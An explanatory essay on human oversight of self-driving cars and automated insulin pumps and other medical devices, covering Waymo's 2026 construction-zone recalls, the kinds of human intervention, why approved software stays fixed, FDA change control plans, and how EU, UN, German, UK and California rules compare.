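# Human oversight and the limits of intervention in self-driving cars and automated medical care

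## What is controlled, and the ways a person can intervene

Human oversight of an automated system means that people monitor it and can step in when it goes wrong. Regulators and operators of driverless cars and automated medical devices forbid anyone to alter or steer some systems' software while it is working, but require that a person be able to overrule other systems at any time. Both rules serve safety, because either a hurried correction by a person or a software error can injure someone.

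Driverless taxis often have difficulty with closed roads. In April 2026, cars run by Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that operates robotaxis in several US cities, drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars passed between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, Waymo attributed the incidents to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

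The medical counterpart is an insulin pump whose glucose sensor fails. A person with type 1 diabetes wears a sensor under the skin that estimates glucose every few minutes, and a program adjusts the flow of insulin to match. If the sensor stops sending readings at night, the program has no current estimate to base the dose on. If the sensor overestimates glucose, the program will deliver more insulin than the sleeping wearer needs, which can cause unconsciousness or death.

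### The systems and their terms

Both machines run a policy, or controller, which is software that turns sensor data into actions such as steering or dosing. In the taxi, the policy is part of an automated driving system (ADS). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out how fully automated vehicles are approved in the EU, defines an ADS as hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis in a specific operational design domain.

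The driving task consists of operational functions, such as steering to stay in lane or braking for a sudden hazard, which happen over milliseconds, and tactical functions, such as choosing a lane or overtaking, which happen over seconds. Choosing the destination is not part of the driving task, so a dispatcher who sends a taxi to a different address is not driving it.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system (ADS) is meant to work, including places, times of day, weather and types of road. It limits risk only to the extent that the software can detect where the domain ends. A manufacturer may exclude construction zones from the domain, but a car that does not recognise a construction zone will drive into one anyway.

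The insulin pump is a closed-loop medical device, which means it measures the patient's state and adjusts treatment by itself, and the treatment then changes the next measurement. Much medical AI has no such loop. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) examines software that flags a possible bleed on a head scan. A radiologist or emergency doctor usually reviews the flag before anyone treats the patient. The worry is that the reviewer will show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

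SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, according to NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, the driver remains fully responsible while the system continuously helps with both steering and speed. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person in the vehicle, called the fallback user, must take over when the system issues a takeover request. At Level 4, the system is fully responsible within a limited service area and needs no driver. The levels describe the feature in use and the role its design assigns to each party, regardless of what people do in practice. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. The scale excludes automatic emergency braking because it acts only for a moment.

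The line between Levels 3 and 4 depends on what happens when the car cannot continue driving. A Level 4 car must handle this itself, by performing a minimal risk manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition, which the European Commission defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. (UN rules of 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition".) A taxi standing in a freeway lane is stable and stopped, but it may not have reduced the risk of a crash. In a commentary on the traffic jams that Waymo cars caused during a power outage in San Francisco, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School said that a car is arguably a Level 3 system if it simply pauses in a live lane to await remote help where a human driver would not.

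### Five kinds of intervention

An intervention in operation is anything a person does to affect the system's behaviour while it is working. People can change the policy, override a single action, supply information or advice, order a stop, or take over entirely. How long each intervention takes matters as much as who has the authority to make it.

Normally only the manufacturer's engineers can change the policy itself, by rewriting or retraining the software, and this is slow. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June, and the company began updating its cars on 16 June and finished by 29 June, six weeks after the Bay Area incidents. The recall affected 3,871 systems, according to NHTSA. Between updates, most medical device manufacturers use a locked algorithm, which does not change itself in use and so gives the same output for the same input. The US Food and Drug Administration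 (FDA) can also authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with a device, which lets the manufacturer make the changes in the plan without a new application.

Changing a setting is a borderline case. A pump's wearer may be able to raise the glucose target, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, imagine a car whose user can adjust the distance at which emergency braking starts. They count this as a form of control exercised in advance. But the software stays the same, and if the regulator approved it for the whole range of settings, choosing one is closer to giving the system information than to giving it a new policy.

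An override replaces one of the system's actions and leaves the policy running. A Level 2 driver who brakes for a cone overrides the car, and a patient who cancels a dose overrides the pump. A runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the controller during operation, can also trigger an override, a warning or a fallback. A human override is useful only if the person has time to use it. In Baum and Laux's example, a person has three different degrees of control over the same car, which needs confirmation before it changes lanes, chooses its own route unless someone objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct it.

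Baum and Laux call a person a "gate" if the system needs their consent, and a "switch" if they can redirect a process that would otherwise run by itself. If a distracted overseer doesn't respond, a system that requires approval won't act, which is an inconvenience, but a system that only allows time for a veto will go ahead, which is a hazard.

Information and advice leave the decision with the software. In driverless cars this takes the form of remote assistance, in which off-site staff give advice or confirmation while the ADS keeps driving. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that approaches an unusual arrangement of cones and sends staff a question about which lane they close. The staff look at live camera feeds and a three-dimensional picture of the scene. They can mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. The ADS weighs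 the answer against its own sensor data before using it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described a similar arrangement and also used an unusual road closure as its example when US Senator Edward Markey asked several companies about their remote staff.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. Waymo told Markey that the whole exchange, including time for a person to look and answer, takes "a matter of seconds". At 105 km/h a car covers about 29 metres each second, so it travels more than 4 metres while a signal crosses one way from a US centre and nearly 150 metres during a five-second exchange. Advice can help with a tactical choice if the car can slow down or wait, but it cannot help with emergency braking, and Waymo does not use it to avoid collisions.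 The pump's wearer also supplies information, by announcing a meal or entering a finger-prick reading, but has more time to do so because glucose changes over minutes.

The word "advice" can understate the person's role. May Mobility, another driverless-car company, told Markey that its staff may approve driving choices outside a vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. If the vehicle cannot proceed without that approval, the staff member is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, even though the ADS can still reject or delay the manoeuvre.

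More people can order a stop: a passenger, remote staff or the wearer of a pump. Under the European Commission's rules, an operator on board or at a distance may request a minimal risk manoeuvre. Giving the order takes a moment, but the car then needs time to find somewhere safe to stop. A company can also halt part of the service for the whole fleet. On 19 May, the day after the Bay Area incidents, Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving, which shrank the area of operation without changing the policy. Stopping a pump is quick, but the insulin already under the skin keeps acting for hours, and a person with type 1 diabetes cannot safely go without insulin for long.

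In a takeover, a person performs the whole task and the policy no longer acts. A Level 2 driver, who should already be watching, can do this almost at once, while a Level 3 fallback user must first notice the request and work out what is going on. A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so a takeover requires remote driving, in which a person outside the vehicle directly controls steering, braking and speed. The companies differ on whether they allow it. Waymo rules it out in its letter to Markey, apart from a tool that prompts a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, which the company had never used outside training. Tesla says in its letter that its staff may take direct control as a last resort, but only once the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. If a stranded car cannot be moved remotely, Waymo sends its own roadside crew to fetch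 it, while Tesla relies on a first responder or one of its field staff. The insulin pump's wearer can return to manual dosing within a minute or two, if awake, but needs to know how much insulin the pump has already given.

### Oversight and control

Regulators must therefore decide, for each system, which of these interventions a person may, must or must not make while it is operating, and what will protect people when nobody is allowed to intervene or could do so in time. They nearly always bar changes to the policy during operation. They bar override and takeover in some systems and require them in others. Under the Commission's rules, a remote operator "shall not drive" a fully automated vehicle, while a Level 2 car is lawful only with a driver who can take over. Regulators usually allow advice and stop orders.

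Oversight means watching a system and being able to act on it, while control means acting on it. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when the risk calls for it, and they judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Someone who watches a system but never intervenes has overseen it without controlling it. Baum and Laux do not consider this watching idle, because the person would have stopped a faulty output if one had appeared. This holds only if the person could have stopped it. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

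Waymo's remote staff only partly meet the definition. They answer requests and do not continuously monitor any vehicle, so the software has to detect a problem before a person hears of it. If a taxi fails to recognise a construction zone, nothing prompts a request for help. Along with the new software, Waymo introduced more remote assistance for cars that enter freeway construction zones, which suggests that the company had seen a gap there too.

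Approval before use is a separate form of control. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, compared US policy on autonomous weapons with US policy on automated vehicles. In both fields they found direct control, which they call a "finger on the button" for weapons and "hands on the wheel" for cars. They also found control by design, which means testing and verifying a system before anyone uses it and, for weapons, legal review. Control by design can make a system predictable, but neither it nor in-service monitoring, which collects evidence on a system's safety after release, gives anyone the power to act during a particular trip.

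Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" broadly enough to include some of this later work. A radiologist who corrects the AI-written report on one patient exercises real-time oversight. A designer who tracks the model's errors over many patients and retrains it exercises what they call systemic oversight, and a compliance officer who orders the retraining exercises compliance oversight. The designer and the compliance officer can help only later patients, so the dispute over intervening during operation concerns the radiologist's position.

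### The chain of safeguards

Where people are not free to intervene, safety depends on a series of safeguards. The controller stays fixed, so the software in use is the software that was tested. A runtime monitor checks the controller as it works. When either detects a fault or the limit of the operating conditions, an automatic fallback brings the car to a minimal risk condition or sets the insulin pump to a preset rate. The next safeguard is a driver, patient, clinician or remote assistant, if one can act in time. Finally, the manufacturer's safety staff and regulators provide outside supervision, and regulators can order a system off the road.

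Waymo resumed freeway trips from 25 June with its new software. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's freeways over incidents in construction zones, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway driving throughout the United States, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. On 20 November it issued another recall, again with a software update as the remedy. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, attributes the recall to problems with closed freeway lanes and intersections under manual traffic control, so the June update had not solved the problem of closed roads.

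## Why approved software is kept fixed while it is in use

Each of Waymo's two recalls in 2026 replaced driving software that had a record on public roads with software that had little or none. Manufacturers and regulators keep software fixed between such updates mainly because safety evidence from a road test or clinical trial applies to the version tested. A later version may behave differently in the same situation.

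A controller's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns sensor data into actions. A neural network can have millions of them, and each one may affect many decisions. If engineers retrain a car's network to recognise closed lanes, the new parameters may also change how the car responds to pedestrians. In continuous learning, also called online learning, the software adjusts its own parameters while in use, so these side effects could occur on the road before anyone had tested for them.

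A closed-loop device also influences the data it would learn from. If an insulin pump's sensor overestimates glucose, the pump gives extra insulin, but the readings stay high, so a learning program would raise its estimate of how much insulin the wearer needs. A locked algorithm would also give too much insulin, but only until the wearer replaced the sensor.

Fixed software also makes accidents easier to investigate, because engineers can rerun the same version on the recorded data. The European Commission requires a driverless car's event log to identify the software present at each event.

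### How many hours of driving one version needs

A footnote in the European Commission's rules gives an indicative safety criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. The figure draws on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it rules out unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which added requirements for automated valet parking, did not change the footnote.

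If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, a manufacturer needs enough hours without a fatal crash that a fleet with exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of avoiding one. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is about 3, so T is about 3/10⁻⁷, or 30 million hours.

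A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week at an average of 20 mph logs 200,000 hours a week. It would need 150 weeks, or nearly three years, to reach 30 million hours, and its software would have to stay the same throughout.

This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. After one death, the fleet would need about 47 million hours, or 237 weeks, for the same confidence. Even a fleet whose true rate was half the criterion would have only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death.

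Frequent updates make the problem worse. If the company issued a new version every six weeks, each version would log 1.2 million hours. With no deaths in that time, the company could be 95% confident only that the rate was below 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 25 times the criterion. It could combine the hours of all its versions, but that would measure only their average safety, and the latest version could be dangerous even if the average were good.

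Continuous learning is the extreme case. If 4,000 cars shared those weekly hours equally and each learned separately, every car would soon have its own version of the software and would add only 50 hours a week to its record. At that rate, one car would need more than 11,000 years to reach 30 million hours, and it would have to stop learning first so that all the hours applied to the same version.

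Approval does not require 30 million hours of driving, however. Under the Commission's rules, an approval authority assesses the manufacturer's safety case, audits its safety management, and carries out or witnesses track and road tests. Simulation can supplement these tests but not replace them. The arithmetic does explain why regulators cannot rely on the road record alone to catch a bad change, since a new version could be several times more dangerous than its predecessor for months before the deaths showed it.

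Less serious events are more common, so companies can compare their rates sooner. If the benchmark were one injury crash per 100,000 hours, the fleet would need to drive 300,000 hours without one, which would take a week and a half. Companies can therefore compare versions on minor crashes or hard braking, but they then have to assume that a version with fewer minor crashes will also have fewer fatal ones. An update could make that assumption false, for example by making a car gentler in city traffic but worse at detecting a stationary truck on a freeway.

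### When evidence carries over to a new version

Engineers can apply some of the evidence from the old version to the new one by showing that the two behave alike. They can replay recorded trips through both and compare the results. They can also use shadow mode, in which the new version runs in cars that the old one is driving but has no control over them. Both methods work well for testing perception, such as whether the software recognises a cone, but less well for testing merges into traffic, because neither shows how other drivers would have reacted to a different manoeuvre.

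Suppose the comparison shows that the versions act differently in only one of every 100 hours of driving. The old record still covers the other 99 hours, but this does not shorten road testing. The new version could exceed the criterion in that one hour alone if its fatality rate there were above 10⁻⁵ per hour. Ruling this out takes 300,000 hours of driving in the changed situations. The fleet meets them for only 2,000 hours a week, so the testing again takes 150 weeks. Engineers can save time by using simulators and test tracks, where they can produce the changed situations as often as they like. The old evidence then applies to the new version to the extent that the comparison was complete and the simulation realistic.

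Evidence about the manufacturer carries over more easily, because a company with sound procedures for testing and reporting still has them after an update. Those procedures do not guarantee that the update works, as Waymo's second recall showed. A draft UN regulation on automated driving systems relies heavily on this kind of evidence. *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the international forum on vehicle rules, records that Japan's representative told a UN meeting in March that the draft regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft regulation on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object.

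### How the FDA authorises changes in advance

In 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for all kinds of medical devices. The FDA's current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a December 2024 version in August 2025. It applies to all three main routes to market: 510(k) clearance for devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale, De Novo classification for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for high-risk devices.

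A plan is optional. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers on the 2024 text, explains the three parts of a plan. The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining a model on new data from the same kind of patient, accepting images from another scanner, or improving performance in a subgroup for which the manufacturer previously had too little data. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

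The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, an FDA presentation (Paulsen, 2024), divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The manufacturer must state in advance what will trigger an evaluation, which statistics it will use and what result counts as a pass. It should also keep the test data separate from the training data. This separation matters more with every update, because engineers who repeatedly check new versions against the same test set can end up fitting the software to that set.

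The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all the changes together. It compares the modified device with the original version. If each update were compared only with the version before it, small losses could add up. For example, if five updates were each allowed to lose one percentage point of sensitivity, the device could miss five more patients in every 100 with the disease.

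Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer checks whether each change is in the description of modifications, was made by the methods in the protocol, and met the performance targets. If so, the company records the change in its quality system and releases it without a new submission. Otherwise, it must assess the change under the ordinary rules, which will usually require a new submission.

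FDA staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancerous lesions while a doctor examines a patient. Its plan allows the manufacturer to speed up detection as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. The manufacturer retrains the model, makes image processing 20% faster and finds that accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original, so it can release the update. If the manufacturer wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it needs a new submission, because the plan did not include that change and the change could significantly affect safety.

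A plan applies only to the version of the device that the FDA authorised with it. A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan must have the plan authorised again, and changes to the plan itself usually need review too. A competitor that seeks 510(k) clearance by comparison with such a device must use the version from before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, it could rely on similarity to software that the FDA had never reviewed.

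The 2025 guidance also covers "continuous learning", in which models update automatically, according to StarFish Medical, a company that develops medical devices. The manufacturer must state whether an update will be manual or automatic, and whether it will be the same everywhere or differ between sites. FDA staff said that automatic updates add complexity and suggested limits on their range. For an adaptive algorithm, Paulsen explained, the agency would also consider how specific the planned changes can be, how the manufacturer will monitor performance, and how users will learn of automatic changes. Local adaptation is the hardest to check because each hospital has its own version and fewer patients to test it on.

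Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with manual updates, the manufacturer releases a series of locked algorithms, each of which stays fixed until its successor passes the agreed tests. The FDA evaluates the tests before the new software exists and does not review the software afterwards. This gets improvements to patients sooner, but safety then depends on whether the agency foresaw what could go wrong and whether the manufacturer follows the protocol.

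### How vehicle and aviation rules treat updates

In the EU and many other countries, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) governs later changes to the software. It defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including a change of configuration parameters. A retrained network therefore counts as an update even if the surrounding code stays the same.

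The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update management system. For each update, the manufacturer identifies the target vehicles, confirms that the software is compatible with their last known configuration and checks whether it affects other systems. It then assesses whether the update adds or alters functions, and whether the existing test results still cover the vehicle. If the update requires an extended or new approval, the manufacturer must also change the software identification number, a code that links the software in the vehicle to its approval.

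The regulation also requires the vehicle to have enough power to finish installing an update. If the update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous software version or enter a safe state. If installing the update while the vehicle is moving might be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive it during installation.

The manufacturer therefore first judges whether old tests still apply, although it must keep records that the authorities can inspect. The definition of an update also fits continuous learning poorly, because a controller that changes its own parameters receives no package. A UN working party discussed this in September 2022. UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that the carmakers' representative supported the group's view that a new version of AI software needs approval before deployment if it is relevant to the vehicle's type approval.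 An expert from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, said that manufacturers would need to freeze and test such software first.

In June 2024 the UN vehicle forum adopted guidance that AI software updates should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification (UNECE, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, 2024). The word "significantly" leaves room for small adjustments.

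The European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles do not ban continuously learning algorithms, but they require manufacturers to document how such algorithms process data and to change the software's identification whenever its function changes in a way that matters for approval. A car that kept relearning how to drive could hardly meet the second requirement, so in practice the driving software has to stay fixed between releases.

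In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval for an update. This lets a company respond to a known danger faster, as Waymo did in June, but no outside body checks the update first.

Aviation regulators have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that finish training before approval and stay fixed in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" AI, which is static in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and treats their assurance as different problems. Neither document is binding.

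### How a fixed model loses accuracy

One argument against freezing approved software is that patients, roads and equipment change even if the software does not. Safety evidence is specific to both the software version and the conditions in which it was tested. During the 150 weeks a fleet would need to demonstrate its safety, cities rebuild junctions and new kinds of vehicle appear, so the earliest hours of driving take place on roads that have changed somewhat by the end.

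Suppose a hospital uses software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It detects 80% of patients who have sepsis and gives a false alarm for 10% of those who do not. If 100 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, the software produces 80 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so 47% of its warnings are correct. The hospital then starts screening healthier patients, of whom only 20 in 1,000 have sepsis. The software now produces 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so only 14% are correct. Its error rates have not changed, but doctors may start to ignore its warnings.

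The error rates can also change, for example when a new laboratory analyser gives slightly higher readings than the old one, or when doctors start ordering a test for different reasons. The FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a real product of this kind, on condition that the manufacturer has a plan for managing its performance after release. The European Commission requires makers of driverless vehicles to have procedures for worn sensors and new traffic scenarios, and to update vehicles if necessary.

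Tests also go out of date. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation, warns that manufacturers can overfit their software to known test scenarios. It recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising the scenarios, and that companies learn from one another's safety incidents, as in aviation. When a fleet's software is fixed, such lessons cannot be applied until the next release. Until then every car has the same fault, whereas human drivers who misread a closed lane do so for different reasons.

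Most of this supports frequent, well-tested updates more than learning in use. A new junction or laboratory analyser affects many cars or patients in the same way, so engineers can retrain the model, test it and release it for all of them. Learning in use has a clearer advantage if individuals differ greatly, or if their needs change faster than a manufacturer can issue updates.

### Adapting within fixed limits

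Insulin dosing meets both conditions. Some people with type 1 diabetes need several times as much insulin as others, and illness or exercise can change one person's needs within days. Some pumps therefore adjust to the wearer. The Omnipod 5 recalculates its baseline delivery from recent insulin use each time the wearer fits a new pod, about every three days.

The manufacturer fixes the rule by which such a pump adapts, and only a few values change. The algorithm is still locked if the wearer's recent history counts as part of the input, because the same history and the same reading always produce the same dose. The manufacturer can therefore test the rule in advance on many histories, including ones with faulty sensor data.

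Limits on the values reduce the harm if the rule goes wrong. A simplified insulin pump might calculate a correction dose by subtracting the target glucose from the current reading and dividing the result by the wearer's sensitivity, which is the fall in glucose that one unit of insulin causes. With a reading of 14 mmol/L, a target of 6 and a sensitivity of 2, the dose is 4 units. If bad data led the pump to halve its estimate of sensitivity to 1, it would deliver 8 units, enough to lower glucose by 16 mmol/L, and the wearer could die. If the software could change the estimate by no more than 20%, to 1.6, the dose would be 5 units and glucose would fall to about 4, near the bottom of the safe range. The limit would also stop the pump from following a real change of more than 20%, so the wearer or doctor would have to change the setting.

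This approach works because the pump has few adjustable values and each has a clear medical meaning. Testing ten settings of one value takes ten sets of tests, but testing every combination takes 1,000 sets for three values and a million for six. A manufacturer could not test a neural network with millions of parameters this way, and limiting each parameter would not reliably limit what the network does. Engineers can still let a driverless car adapt in narrower ways while the network that recognises pedestrians and closed lanes stays fixed. For example, the car can estimate how slippery the road is and lengthen its following distance within a set range.

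## What rules let a person do while the system is running

Regulators limit what people may do to an automated system as well as what the system may do by itself. Most rules for driverless vehicles let a person stop the vehicle or respond to queries it sends, but few let anyone steer it while it is moving.

The table compares five sets of rules for self-driving vehicles with two that require a person to be able to override the system: UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 driver assistance, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

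| Rules | Stop or switch off | Approve or advise | Take over from inside | Drive from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Operators and passengers may request a stop | Operator may confirm a manoeuvre at standstill | At standstill in dual-mode vehicles; otherwise up to 6 km/h | Only within 10 metres, in sight, up to 6 km/h |
| UN Regulation 185 (draft) and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Remote termination | Mentioned but not defined | Driver or fallback user, after a deactivation procedure | Not defined; no remote fallback user |
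| Germany | Technical supervisor may deactivate the system | Technical supervisor may approve alternative manoeuvres | Driver, in vehicles that have one | Under trial rules until November 2030 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Left to operator licensing | Left to operator licensing | User-in-charge, after a transition demand | No such role in the Act |
| California | Regulator may restrict a fleet | Remote assistant | Test driver, during tests that require one | Trained remote driver |
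| UN Regulation 171 | Driver, at any time | Driver may initiate manoeuvres | Driver, at any time | Does not apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseer must be able to halt the system safely | Overseer may disregard an output | Overseer must be able to override an output | Does not apply |

### The EU rules for driverless vehicles

The European Commission's 2022 regulation defines an on-board operator and a remote intervention operator and gives them the same powers, although the remote operator may use them only when it is safe. Either may activate, restart or deactivate the automated driving system (ADS), request a stop, or change the route. Either may also confirm a manoeuvre the ADS proposes, but only while the vehicle is stationary. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, either may request that the stopped vehicle move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h.

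In all these cases the operator "shall not drive" and the ADS continues to perform the driving task. This is hard to reconcile with the power to deactivate the ADS, because a moving vehicle would then have no driver. The provision makes sense only if the vehicle stops first.

Passengers have fewer powers. They must be able to request a minimal risk manoeuvre and, if the manufacturer's safety concept includes remote operators, to call one. The ADS selects where to stop, and the vehicle may not move again until its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone.

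The regulation allows some manual driving, for maintenance or after a minimal risk manoeuvre, at no more than 6 km/h. The person driving need not sit in the vehicle, but must stay within 10 metres and keep it in direct line of sight. Unless it has failed, the ADS must keep detecting obstacles and help the person stop in time. In the United States, Tesla lets remote staff drive a stranded car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) from an operations centre, which would break both the speed and distance limits.

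A vehicle that people can drive faster than 6 km/h counts as a dual-mode vehicle. It has a driver's seat and two modes, manual and fully automated, and may change between them only at a standstill. A person in the driver's seat who notices a danger on a motorway can therefore request a stop but cannot take the wheel. Level 3 cars, which the EU approves under a separate UN regulation, let the driver take over while the car is moving. One likely reason for the difference is that EU law exempts fully automated vehicles from monitoring whether a driver is available, so the car may be unable to detect whether the person is awake.

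The European Commission's amendment of March 2026 left the operators' powers and the standstill rule unchanged. It mainly concerns automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and returns to its user. Manufacturers could previously register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type per year in the EU. The Commission lifted this limit for valet parking but added technical requirements, including a maximum speed of 30 km/h.

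Under the amendment, a user can normally switch valet parking on or off only in a parking space or a designated handover area. Manufacturers must test what happens when someone tries to override or deactivate the system while the car is moving, either from outside or with the controls inside. After an intervention from inside, driving continues "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer". Turning the steering wheel therefore does not have to give the person control, as long as the manufacturer has said in advance what the car will do.

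The amendment also rewrote the definitions of operational and tactical functions, which no longer refer to milliseconds and seconds.

These rules cover the approval of vehicles. Each member state still decides how vehicles may operate in its traffic, so it can add its own conditions, such as requiring a supervisor.

### The UN regulations and their status

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum on vehicle rules voted for two regulations on automated driving systems, both with the same technical requirements. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement, lets countries recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26, under a 1998 agreement, also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

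Regulation 185, the new United Nations regulation on driverless vehicles, is not yet in force. The United Nations notice of 30 July still labels it a draft. The period for objections runs until the end of January 2027, and if the regulation is then adopted, it will enter into force the same day. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, followed the same timetable, with a notice on 22 July 2020 and entry into force on 22 January 2021, according to a United Nations treaty record. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new regulation was expected to enter into force in roughly one month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. Trade publications that describe Regulation 185 as adopted are referring to the June vote.

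The global technical regulation needs no such waiting period, but it does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that after the vote, each country is expected to begin incorporating all or part of the text into its own law. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why to the forum in writing.

Both texts classify people by what they do. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary on the website NewlyPossible.org, lists three roles for users: driver, fallback user and passenger. In the glossary, a fallback user must be inside the vehicle, whereas SAE International's standard includes a remote fallback user who could take over from elsewhere. AUTOCRYPT explains that the UN texts also distinguish features that need a fallback user from those that do not.

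The powers of remote staff are less clear. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a summary of a proposal to the UN working group, counts 19 references to "remote" in the draft regulation. Only one term, remote termination, has a definition. In October 2026 the United Kingdom proposed sorting remote support into four categories, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations:

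- remote termination, which disables the automated features until someone reverses the order
- remote fleet management, in which staff observe vehicles without driving them
- remote assistance
- remote driving.

A separate proposal would change the official guidance to say that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, both terms cover cases where the ADS needs support with tactical functions but still performs the entire driving task. This is close to the EU's position. However, guidance is not binding, and the UK paper left open whether remote assistance needs new requirements.

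Countries also disagree about what should happen when a user asks to switch the system off. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council told the working group in October that the draft could be read as requiring the ADS to begin handing over whenever a user asks. For features that need no fallback user, they proposed that the ADS begin a handover only if it determines that the person is available to drive, even when the user asks for one. If the person is not suitably engaged when the time runs out, the ADS would stop the handover and could resume driving if the user had started the process.

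### Germany, the United Kingdom and California

German law requires a technical supervisor for vehicles that drive without a driver. *Automated Driving Roles* describes the supervisor as a natural person who can approve alternative manoeuvres or deactivate the automated function without continuously driving. For example, if a fallen tree blocks a lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line, it can propose doing so and the supervisor can approve. Germany's Road Traffic Act also requires the vehicle to check a manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the vehicle must reject it and enter a minimal risk condition.

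German law permits both advice and remote driving but treats them as different jobs. Under trial rules that run from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2030, a person outside the vehicle may drive it if they meet requirements on licensing, suitability, workplace and communications. While driving, they legally count as the driver.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses more on who is responsible for the vehicle than on which controls a person may use. An authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives when its automated feature is engaged. Some features also require a user-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who must be qualified to drive and ready to respond to a "transition demand" (the Act's term for a takeover request). While the feature is driving, this person generally cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives, but keeps a driver's other duties.

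On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. The Act does not list the responses the way the EU regulation does, so much depends on the licensing rules. The government has not yet brought the full authorisation and licensing system into force.

California's current autonomous vehicle regulations allow both remote driving and remote assistance. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced their approval on 28 April 2026. They are the most significant revision since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

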